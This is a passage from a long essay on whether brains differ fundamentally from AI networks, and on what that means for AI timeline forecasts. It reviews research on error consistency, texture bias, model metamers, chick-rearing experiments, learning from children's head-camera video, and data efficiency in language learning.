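| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
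| Network A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Network B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

Network A agrees with the person on eight pictures (seven that both get right and one that both get wrong), and network B agrees on six. Some agreement is bound to happen by chance, because two observers who are usually right will often be right together. If their mistakes were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

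expected = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies. Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Network A scores (0.8 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375, and network B scores (0.6 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25. A score of 1 means identical patterns of right and wrong answers, and 0 means no more overlap than expected by chance. A single shared mistake accounts for most of the gap between these two scores, so real experiments need hundreds of pictures.

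A high score doesn't prove that two systems work the same way. A score near zero is stronger evidence that they work differently, because systems that use the same method should find the same pictures hard.

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen standard CNNs. On pictures whose shape and texture suggested different objects, pairs of people scored 0.331 for error consistency. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN with 50 layers, scored 0.068 with people, and AlexNet scored 0.080. CORnet-S has feedback loops and fit neurons well on Brain-Score, but its mistakes were still much less like people's (0.066) than like ResNet-50's (0.711).

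Part of this gap comes from the difference in accuracy. On silhouettes, people averaged 75% correct and the CNNs 54%, so κ between them can't exceed about 0.56, even if the network gets nothing right that the person gets wrong. The experiment also translated the networks' thousand ImageNet categories into the sixteen that people chose from. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found that this translation biased the networks towards certain answers, which made them look more alike than they were. Agreement between networks and people is therefore low, but probably not as low as the experiment suggested.

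### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the pictures with conflicting shape and texture for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a program that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, then a masking pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

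Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16, another CNN, 17.2%. All three networks chose the texture more often, which for a cat with an elephant's skin means answering "elephant".

The networks' preference for texture came largely from their training pictures. A network that could only use patches nine pixels wide, far too small to contain an object's shape, still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. A CNN can therefore do well on ImageNet without learning much about shape. Geirhos and colleagues then gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the object. The patch network scored only 10% on these pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them chose shape over texture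 81% of the time, up from 22%, with no change to its architecture.

It also coped better with almost every kind of distortion tested except blur. Training on both the original and repainted pictures, with a final round on the originals, raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 76.7%. Most of the texture bias that had looked like a deep difference between CNNs and people came from a training set that rewarded texture.

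### Distorted pictures

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Ninety people gave 85,120 answers to 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, rotated photographs and images with added noise. The team tested 52 networks on the same pictures.

The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their mistakes had changed much less than their accuracy. Averaged over all 17 sets, κ with people was 0.165 for AlexNet, 0.208 for ResNet-50 and 0.281 for CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. The most accurate network, a CNN called Noisy Student, had a κ of 0.169.

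The average combines two patterns. More accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures and the shape-texture conflicts, where people still did better than the networks. Greater accuracy did not make networks' mistakes more human-like on the other twelve sets, where networks had overtaken people.

The same team also compared networks with each other to separate the effects of architecture and training data. The table gives κ between ResNet-50 and a CNN with a different architecture, trained on the same images, and then between ResNet-50 and another ResNet-50 trained on the repainted ImageNet.

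| Test pictures | Different architecture, same training pictures | Same architecture, different training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Repainted photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Outlines | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Shape-texture conflicts | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Changing the training pictures altered the networks' mistakes more than changing the architecture did, although the difference was tiny for silhouettes. Across all 52 networks, the size of the training set was the strongest predictor of human-like mistakes. Transformers made more human-like mistakes than CNNs, but this difference was smaller than the one associated with training set size.

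CLIP's advantage is harder to explain. Retraining a ResNet-50 on labels CLIP produced gave no real improvement, and a version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 did badly on most distorted pictures. The advantage seems to have come from combining a transformer with learning from text, so architecture did matter for CLIP.

### Images that only a network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used a stricter test, with images derived from the networks themselves. They recorded the activity that a photograph produced in one layer of a network. Then they took an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. Unlike in training, the weights stayed fixed and only the image changed.

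They called the result a model metamer, after the term for colours that differ physically but look identical. Once the metamer produces the same activity as the photograph in one layer, it does so in all later layers too, so the network gives both the same label. If networks ignore only the details that people also ignore, people should be able to name the object in a metamer.

People mostly couldn't recognise the metamers. In the first experiment, 22 people sorted photographs and metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs, but people recognised fewer of those from deeper layers. With metamers from the last layers, they did little better than guessing, and many of the images looked like noise. The result held for ten vision networks, five of which had learned from larger datasets, and for two networks that recognise spoken words. Changing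 the training or the architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as the originals.

Other networks also tended to fail to recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. Each network therefore seems to have quirks of its own, since the other networks should have recognised its metamers if they all ignored the same things. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this explanation. Metamers that matched the late layers of several CNNs at once could look natural and recognisable, presumably because the quirks of different networks cancelled out.

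Nobody can run this procedure on a person, because it needs complete access to the activity at one stage of processing. A picture tailored to one person's visual cortex might look like noise to everyone else. In that case, idiosyncratic responses would not distinguish networks from brains.

### Small changes that mislead networks

A change to a photograph that people hardly notice can make a network confidently mislabel it. Critics often cite these adversarial images as proof that networks see nothing like people do. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes also affect people's perception.

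In their first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered pictures and chose between the true category and the one the alteration was meant to make networks output. The participants' error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with control pictures, which had the same alteration flipped upside down. Flipping it keeps the amount of change the same but removes most of the effect on networks.

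The alterations in that experiment were fairly strong and might simply have hidden useful details. Three further experiments, with almost 400 people each, included weaker alterations and set no time limit on viewing. People saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat, often when the picture showed something else. Their choices leaned by roughly 4 to 6 percentage points towards the version that networks favoured, and stronger alterations had a larger effect.

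People and networks therefore respond to some of the same faint patterns, but an alteration that completely changes a network's answer changes a person's only slightly. Veerabadran and colleagues think the effect comes from statistical regularities in natural images rather than from the details of any network's design.

Researchers disagreed about earlier experiments that used more visible manipulations. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate how a machine will label a misleading image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for these choices, agreement fell nearly to chance. People may have been guessing from superficial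 features such as colour. The later experiments are less open to this objection because participants chose between two versions of the same picture.

Engineers can train networks to resist such alterations, but this doesn't make them human-like in general. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained this way relied more on shape, as people do, but rotating a picture by 90 degrees halved their accuracy. Qian and colleagues found that this training made networks much more like each other but no more like monkeys.

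### The Bowers debate

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticise ranking networks by how well they predict brain activity or behaviour. The benchmarks mostly use large collections of pictures in which many features vary together. An ordinary photograph of a cat shows both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on fur will give the same answer. Psychologists test which feature matters by changing one at a time. Bowers and colleagues argue that networks reproduce almost none of the findings from such experiments.

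Several researchers published replies. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, accept much of the diagnosis but blame the data and learning algorithms, both of which engineers can change. Golan and colleagues (2023) argue that neural networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so a failed test counts against a particular network and not against all of them. James DiCarlo and colleagues, including creators of Brain-Score, object that the critics offer no better model that works on actual images, and propose adding more human tests to the benchmarks.

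Bowers and colleagues are right that a good score on ordinary photographs can't show which features a network uses. The image of a cat with elephant skin revealed a difference that years of accuracy tests had missed. But the reply from Golan and colleagues matters more for forecasting, because forecasters would be justified in holding a special prior for brains only if the failures persisted however engineers built and trained their networks. The reply's weakness is that if every failure counts against only one network, no experiment could count against networks as a class. Its defenders therefore need to build networks that pass the tests.

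### What larger models changed

By 2026, some networks matched people's shape bias. The figures below come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which used the pictures and human answers from the 2021 study.

| Observer | Choices by shape | Accuracy on altered pictures | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |
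| ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| OpenCLIP with blurred input | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |

Other researchers had suggested that Imagen makes human-like choices because it learned to generate images instead of just labelling them. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, it chose by shape as often as people do, and its mistakes became more human-like than Imagen's. Even ResNet-101, an ordinary CNN, chose the shape 80% of the time on blurred images, without retraining.

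The human eye also loses fine detail, and the visual system is less sensitive to it when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The researchers chose the amount of blur that gave the best score, but a filter based on separate measurements of human sensitivity did nearly as well, with a κ of 0.365. Part of the apparent difference between brains and networks therefore came from the input that reached them.

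Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, have made the most human-like mistakes so far. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, grouped distortions by how difficult people found them. CNNs made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers when distortions were mild, but less human-like ones when they were severe. Vision-language models did well in both cases. With mild distortions, several models chose the same wrong answers as people almost as often as other people did. But no model's overall agreement with people came close to the agreement between two people. The vision-language models tested were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

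Adding language can also cause mistakes that people would rarely make. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that models gave memorised answers about 76% of the time when familiar things had been altered, such as animals with an unusual number of legs. In one small model, a simple classifier could read the leg count from the vision component's output with 95% accuracy. After the language component had processed the same information, accuracy fell to 50%. Because the vision component's output contained the leg count, the failure seems more like a training problem than a limit on what networks can detect.

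### Does greater accuracy bring networks closer to primates?

Two recent studies have conflicting results. In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) trained 11 networks to distinguish ten kinds of object and compared them with people who saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The more accurate networks were more consistent with people about which pictures were hard, with a correlation of 0.90.

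Qian and colleagues used recordings from visual areas V4 and IT in two monkeys. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the combination of neurons that best separated the two and used it to score how car-like or plane-like each picture was. They did the same for each network, then correlated the scores picture by picture. The two monkeys' scores had a correlation of 0.57 with each other, while the scores from 43 networks had an average correlation of 0.29 with the monkeys'. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet resembled the monkeys less (r = −0.70), and those trained on larger datasets averaged only 0.24.

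These results conflict less than they seem to. The monkeys in the second study only looked at the pictures, so it measured the decisions a classifier could make from their neurons, not the monkeys' own decisions. It also used only 100 neurons per monkey. Networks' behaviour can also keep becoming more human-like while their match with neurons stalls, as in Gokce and Schrimpf's scaling results.

Accuracy and human-like mistakes can also rise together only up to a point. A network that gets everything right has no mistakes to share with people, so its κ must be zero. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible κ on the pictures from the 2021 study is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 67%. Once networks pass human accuracy, their mistakes become less like people's partly because they are better at the task.

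### Training on human judgements

If ordinary training doesn't produce human-like behaviour, researchers can train on human judgements directly. The largest collection asks people to look at three pictures and choose the odd one out. A network can do the same by scoring the similarity of each pair and turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose it gives a cat and a dog a similarity of 2, and gives a truck a similarity of 0 with each of them. The probability of picking the truck is then

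e² / (e² + e⁰ + e⁰) = 7.39 / 9.39 ≈ 79%

Researchers can keep the network fixed and learn only a new weighting of its features that makes these probabilities match people's choices, which substantially improves predictions of those choices. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best predictor is also the most human-like network. They fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgements, then used each fitted network in turn to produce artificial answers as inconsistent as people's. When they fitted all 20 networks to these answers, the network that had produced them was the best predictor less than 80% of the time, even with millions of answers.

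Guessing would have succeeded 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but reweighting can cause one network to be mistaken for another. A network that predicts human judgements well after reweighting may not have been especially human-like before it.

There is less evidence that such training makes networks more capable. Qian and colleagues cite an experiment in which matching a network to activity in monkey IT brought its behaviour closer to people's and made it harder to mislead. But Gokce and colleagues found that training on brain recordings slightly reduced accuracy.

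### Architecture or training?

Only differences that persist when training changes would support the claim that brains differ in kind from artificial networks. Texture bias is not such a difference, since training on new pictures removed most of it from a CNN with the same architecture, and blurring the input had a similar effect without retraining. Early CNNs did badly on unfamiliar distortions, but larger training sets brought networks up to human accuracy on most of them.

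Metamers and the remaining gap in error consistency are better candidates for a difference in kind. Both have persisted despite several changes of architecture and much larger datasets. But nearly all the networks in these experiments learned by gradient descent from still pictures, whereas people grow up moving around among objects. Xu and colleagues found that networks of the same family, especially CNNs, make similar mistakes, but couldn't tell how much was due to architecture and how much to training. To settle this, researchers would have to give brain-like and standard architectures the same experience and see whether the difference remained.

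Even a permanent difference in mistakes would not limit what networks can do. Noisy Student beat people by about 11 percentage points on the distorted pictures, although people's mistakes matched each other's much more closely than they matched the network's. Such differences matter more for forecasts of when people will use AI than for forecasts of its abilities, because a machine that fails in unexpected places is harder to supervise.

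## Development: how much is built in and how much data learning takes

When people are compared with vision networks, they have the advantage of years spent moving among objects, as well as whatever evolution built into them. Rohin Shah doubted that evolution had built in much, but he said in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that researches AI timelines, that if it had, "I just lengthen my timelines basically" (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*).

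The more evolution built into the brain, the more of its work engineers would have to repeat. Shah mentions that other forecasters, the Median Group, shared part of his view but thought AGI was extremely far off because evolution had used more computation than anyone could match. Shah thought engineers could be far more efficient than evolution.

He also had reasons to doubt the evidence for innate knowledge. A baby can learn a lot in a month of looking around. It can move and notice that the world has three dimensions, and push things to see what happens. By the time psychologists test babies for a grasp of cause or number, they have had a long time to learn by the standards of an AI system.

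Shah's reasoning has a gap, though. If children learn a lot from little data, the cause could be built-in knowledge, experience that is richer than it looks, or a better way of learning. Showing that babies know little at birth rules out only the first. If children learn by a method that engineers don't have, that is also a reason to expect longer timelines.

### Nativists and empiricists

In psychology, nativists think that important knowledge is innate, and empiricists think that it comes from experience. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) point out in *Computational origins of shape perception* that both camps agree genes give a learner its starting assumptions. Nativists think that some of these assumptions are about particular things, such as objects, space or number, while empiricists think that they are all general and that experience supplies the particulars. A CNN also starts with built-in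 assumptions, whereas a transformer is close to a blank slate.

Newborn babies look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at other arrangements. Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, review evidence that this preference appears within minutes of birth, and that newly hatched chicks and tortoises share it without having seen a face. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, chicks hatched in darkness approached points of light if the points moved like a walking animal. The chicks were as attracted to a cat's movements as to a hen's.

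It is less clear whether the face preference is specific to faces. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* argues that newborns may like several properties that faces combine, such as more detail in the upper half. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that neither chicks nor human newborns generally prefer top-heavy patterns. They also recorded neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. These neurons responded strongly to a face-like pattern and much less when it was upside down or lopsided.

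Even so, the cortex seems to need experience of faces to develop face areas. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes macaques whose carers wore masks for the animals' first year. Brain scans then showed no face areas in IT, although areas for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. Kobylkov and Vallortigara note that normally raised monkeys looked at faces before they had face areas. They suggest that a simple innate circuit, perhaps below the cortex, draws the animal's attention to faces, and that the cortex learns from what the animal then sees.

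Artificial networks can develop face-selective units without any innate preference for faces. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from AlexNet's training images. The network still told faces apart without a significant loss of accuracy, and it still developed units that responded mainly to faces, though less exclusively than usual. So a face-selective area in an adult brain is weak evidence for innate knowledge of faces. An innate preference that only steers attention selects what the brain learns from, and AI companies already do this for their models by choosing the training data.

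### Chicks and networks in the same room

Shah's complaint about experienced babies doesn't apply to chicks in controlled-rearing experiments, where experimenters control everything a chick sees from the moment it hatches. Justin Wood of Indiana University hatched 35 chicks in darkness and kept them for their first week in chambers with screens for walls. Each chick saw a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first object they see, so in the second week Wood showed each chick its object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other, and measured where it spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from the familiar angles and from 11 new ranges of angles.

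Artificial networks usually train on millions of pictures of thousands of kinds of object. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, instead gave networks visual input like the chicks'. They rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a simulated animal around inside and recorded what it would have seen. They then trained networks on 10,000 of these images without labels, starting from random weights. To test the networks, they fitted a simple classifier to the networks' features and measured how well it could tell the two objects apart from new angles. CNNs trained by five different methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

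Some of this success was built in. A 34-layer CNN scored 76.1% before any training, and training added only 4.2 points. A 10-layer CNN improved from 60.1% to 88.9% with training. Vision transformers, which have less built-in structure, also learned the task and matched or exceeded the chicks, though they did slightly worse than comparable CNNs.

Pandey and colleagues argue that the chicks' experience is richer than it looks. A chick in the chamber sees only one object, but it sees an enormous number of views of it. If an animal's visual system takes in a new image every tenth of a second and the animal is awake half the time, it receives about 3 million images in its first week. The largest training set in the experiment had 80,000 images, which on the same assumptions is about four hours of a chick's life.

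The comparison favours the networks in that the classifier received labels and usually trained on 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, whereas the chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. When the researchers gave the classifier a single range, its scores fell but stayed well above chance. In a version without labels, most of the networks could still reconstruct the familiar object more accurately than the unfamiliar one.

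Pandey, Wood and Wood used the same method to study shape. Untrained transformers grouped objects by colour, but after training on views from a chamber with one object, they grouped new objects by shape, as chicks do. They did not develop this ability when the simulated animal could look or move in fewer ways. The training included random changes to the images' colours, which would discourage any network from relying on colour, but the researchers found that a simulated retina could replace these changes.

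The networks did less well in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, another study from this line of research. Chicks raised with one object on one background all later recognised the object against new backgrounds. None of the artificial chicks did, whichever learning algorithm they used, because they had learned the object and its background together. In a related study, *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, chicks raised with line drawings failed to learn to recognise objects. Transformers failed in the same way, but the built-in assumptions of CNNs let them learn from the drawings.

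Justin Wood writes in *Solving the origins of knowledge*, a 2025 essay from the International Congress of Infant Studies, that networks with no innate knowledge develop the object perception and social behaviour of newborn animals, and that the same happens for number and language. The failure with backgrounds is a good reason for caution. Samantha Wood, who works on the same experiments, gives a more moderate version, in which a general-purpose network gains such abilities by being coupled to a body that evolution has shaped for its surroundings. On that view, a good part of what is built in lies outside the brain.

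### A belief that experience doesn't change

The best evidence for nativism in these chambers concerns object permanence, the expectation that things still exist when they go out of sight. Wood, Ullman and colleagues raised four chicks in a world where this expectation was false (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). Whenever an object went behind one of two screens, it came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this thousands of times over four days and never saw a normal disappearance. When the researchers then left the object hidden, all four chicks waited by the screen it had gone behind, as did four chicks raised in a normal world.

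Eight chicks is a small sample, but each showed the preference clearly in its own trials. The false world was as predictable as the normal one, so a network trained to predict it would presumably have learned its rules.

Wood and colleagues think the expectation of object permanence forms before hatching. While the chick is in the egg, waves of spontaneous activity cross its retina, and these waves hold together and move smoothly, much as objects do. A general learner could pick up object permanence from them and then lose the ability to revise it. The chick would hatch with knowledge it had learned from training data generated by its own body. Some visual experience can still disrupt the expectation, since chicks that see objects jump about in plain view develop impaired object permanence.

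Steven Byrnes, who sees the brain as mostly a blank learner, suggests another explanation in *woods new preprint on object permanence*. The brainstem may keep a rough map of where something worth approaching was last seen, using a fixed, unlearned procedure. If so, another part of the chick's brain could have learned the rule of the false world without affecting where the chick stood. The experiment can't rule this out because it measured only where the chick stood.

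Neither explanation gives forecasters much reason to lengthen their timelines. A genome can encode a short tracking rule, and engineers could write one or let a network learn it from ordinary video, where hidden objects often reappear. Shah's worry would be more serious if animals were born with something that networks couldn't learn from any available data.

### Video from children's heads

Several teams have attached cameras to young children and trained networks on the recordings. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, used video from three children and found that general-purpose methods learned useful visual categories from it. In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023), Orhan and Lake trained separate networks on each child's video. Their best networks, trained on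 about 200 hours from one child, averaged about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet.

In 2024 Vong and colleagues added language, training a network on 61 hours of one child's video together with the words people said around the child. Given a word and four pictures from the same child's recordings, the network chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This showed that a network can learn some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience. With pictures of objects on plain backgrounds, which the child had never seen, accuracy was only about 35%.

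Two experiments from 2026 used a larger collection, BabyView, and got very different results. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a vision transformer on 868 hours of video from 34 children, about three months of waking life. The network received one frame, plus a tenth of the patches from another frame less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this, it had to use the first frame for how things looked and the few visible patches to work out how they had moved.

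The researchers could then probe the network without training it further. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they shifted one small patch of the cup in the input and checked what else moved in the prediction. Whatever moved with the patch belonged to the same object.

When given a view for each eye, the network judged with over 90% accuracy which of two points was further away. It nearly matched specialised systems at tracking motion and separating objects, even though those systems had learned from human labels or from simulations with known answers. It scored nearly 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to a block when a hand pulls away the one beneath it. A version trained on 132 hours of data from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

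Aw and colleagues didn't give these tests to children. They assumed people would get nearly everything right and used the specialised systems as a substitute. The result is still striking, because V-JEPA2, an established video model, did well on the physics test after its usual training but not after training on the children's video. That video was enough for a model with a better way of learning from it.

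In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) tried to teach language to two common types of vision-language model by training them on the same collection. They tested the models with about 3,700 questions that involved matching a word or sentence to a picture, using only words from each model's training data. Both types did little better than guessing. When trained instead on a similar quantity of captioned photographs, they did nearly as well as CLIP.

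The difference lies in how well the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured this by scoring how similar each utterance was to what the camera saw at that moment, then shuffling the utterances and scoring them again. The measure is 0 if shuffling makes no difference, meaning the words carry no information about the scene, and 1 if the original and shuffled scores separate perfectly. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193 and the children's recordings 0.012. Most of what adults say near a child does not seem to describe what is in front of the child.

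Children learn to talk anyway. They may use signals that the recordings lack, such as where a parent is looking, or they may have a better method for connecting a word with something they saw an hour ago. Lin and colleagues suspect that the learning method is the main bottleneck, and have opened a public competition to find a better one that uses only this video. Vong and colleagues' success came mostly from familiar scenes and covered single words, without grammar, so it doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues' result.

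### The gap in words

For language, the usual comparison is between the words a child hears and the text a model trains on. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard

20,000 × 365 × 13 ≈ 95 million words

by the age of 13. Most leading AI companies no longer publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, an open model from 2025. A token is a word or part of a word, and in English averages about three quarters of a word, so this is roughly 27 trillion words. The ratio is about 280,000 to 1. Hearing that much at the child's rate would take 3.7 million years.

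This ratio is a poor measure of how much worse the model is at learning, partly because the model acquires far more knowledge than a 13-year-old has, in over a hundred languages. A fairer test would measure how much text a model needs to reach the child's level.

The BabyLM competitions, which began in 2023, come closer to this. Entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, and the organisers test them on grammar and understanding. In the first round, the winning models scored higher than some models trained on trillions of words. Attempts to imitate childhood by training on simple sentences first mostly failed. In the 2024 round, the winner combined two standard training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing ones. Models that used more computation on the same text generally did better, and no entry trained on both images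 and text beat the organisers' baselines. The 2025 round capped the number of passes through the text at ten and added a category in which models could learn by interacting with another model.

These results suggest that much of grammar can be learned without trillions of words. They are weaker evidence about knowledge and reasoning, which a 13-year-old has but a model trained on 100 million words mostly lacks. Some of that difference must come from parts of a child's life other than the words they hear or read.

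Vision is the largest omission by volume. At Pandey and colleagues' rate of ten images a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day sees about 430,000 images daily, and before turning three has seen more than the 400 million images that CLIP trained on. Most of the child's images are nearly identical to the ones just before them, but the chick experiments suggest that slightly different views of the same thing are useful.

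A child also acts on the world, and Shah thought this might be where people get their sense of causation, since dropping a cup is an experiment in a way that reading about it is not. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, made a similar argument at a 2023 panel transcribed in MIT CBMM's *CBMM10 Panel*. Perona said that correlations are enough for prediction, but a machine that has to change the world needs to understand causes, and it must be able to run experiments to do that. Parents also help a child learn by answering questions, correcting mistakes and naming what the child points at. Video from a camera worn on a child's head records some of this, but a network trained on the video can't ask questions.

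The genome is small, but nobody knows how to convert the evolutionary search that produced it into an equivalent amount of text. Leaving that search out makes children look like more efficient learners than they are, while counting every ancestor's life as training data makes them look extremely inefficient.

### Does AGI need to learn as efficiently as people?

The weak version of the data-efficiency argument is that people need less data, so powerful AI is far off. Kokotajlo rejects this for the same reason he rejects other appeals to what is special about brains. He then draws on the forecaster Ajeya Cotra to build a much better version, which is meant to pass the two-part test.

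The argument is that transformative AI would have to learn from about as little data as people do. There is plenty of data for call-centre work and driving, but automating those wouldn't transform the world. Automating the work of running companies, leading armies, designing chips and writing AI theory might. An AI that learned these jobs slowly would make many serious mistakes, and by the time it had enough experience, the world might have changed so much that its skills were out of date.

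The other half of the argument is that engineers won't soon build networks that learn from as little data as people do. Networks need less data as they get bigger, but if the trend continues, they will still be less efficient than people after growing a few hundredfold or more. Engineers could use computation to search for a better design, but evolution's search took so long that modest extra computation seems unlikely to be enough. Efficient learning also doesn't seem to require a large brain, so if engineers haven't achieved it in small networks after decades of work, there is little reason to expect them to achieve it in large ones within another decade.

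Kokotajlo did not yet believe this argument. He had made up its claims to be persuasive, without checking them, and some seemed false to him. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case against aeroplanes.

At the MIT panel, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning, objected that people had been comparing what an MIT undergraduate and a blank network can learn from a little data, even though the undergraduate has twenty years of experience to draw on. He thought it was fairer to compare the undergraduate with a large language model that has already been trained, and that on a new task "there's not nearly so much difference in statistical efficiency". He was referring to few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. People learn quickly because they bring a rich prior to a new problem, and Hinton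 saw no reason why a machine couldn't have one too.

This is a good reply to the figure of 280,000 to 1, because a model is trained once and then copied. If a million copies are running, 27 trillion words of training comes to 27 million words per copy, less than a third of what the 13-year-old has heard. On the same panel, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution. The internet was already available, and AI would have been much harder to build without it.

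Hinton's reply also changes Shah's question. If training on the internet can give a machine the head start that evolution and childhood give a person, engineers need only enough data to produce an equivalent. They don't need to know how much of the human head start comes from genes and how much from experience. A finding that it is mostly innate would then lengthen timelines mainly for abilities that leave few traces in text, images or video.

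But Hinton gave no measurements, and a rich prior helps only with tasks that resemble something in it. Lin and colleagues cite WearVQA, a 2026 benchmark on which vision-language models trained on web-scale data correctly answered only 24% to 52% of questions about scenes from wearable cameras. These scenes include the blurry, unplanned views that people deal with all day. The benchmark doesn't test how quickly a model could learn to do better, so it is only indirect evidence against Hinton. Few-shot learning also usually lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt, so it is a poor match for the way an employee learns a job over a year.

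Kokotajlo's claim that decades of failure predict more failure now looks wrong for basic physical understanding. In the experiments with children's video, a new training method achieved with 132 hours from one child what an established method couldn't with 868 hours from many children, and it did so without a much larger network or anything like evolution's search. The claim has held up so far for learning words from everyday life, though CLIP and its successors learned the same words years ago from captions. Where captions already exist, a model can learn words without being as efficient as a child.

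How much humans' data efficiency matters therefore depends on the job. Two of the four jobs on Kokotajlo's list, designing chips and writing AI theory, leave long written records, and a machine can check much of the work by simulation or proof, so an AI can easily practise millions of times. A chief executive, by contrast, may make a few dozen large decisions in a career and wait years to learn whether they were right, and more computation can't shorten that wait. If data efficiency holds AI back anywhere, it will probably be in jobs like that.

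## Physiology: what neurons compute and how synapses learn

People might need less data than artificial networks because living tissue computes or learns in a way that the networks don't. What a single neuron computes affects forecasters' estimates of the brain's total computation, and how its synapses learn bears on whether engineers are missing a better learning method.

### Copying one neuron with a network

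A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, receives thousands of synapses on its branching dendrites. Unlike the inputs of an artificial neuron, the signals from these synapses can interact on a branch before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, asked how large an artificial network must be to copy such a cell.

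Nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a living neuron, so the researchers used a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The simulation divides the dendrites into short compartments and calculates the voltage in each. The researchers sent random spikes into the simulated cell's synapses and recorded when the cell fired. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, from the same spikes, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

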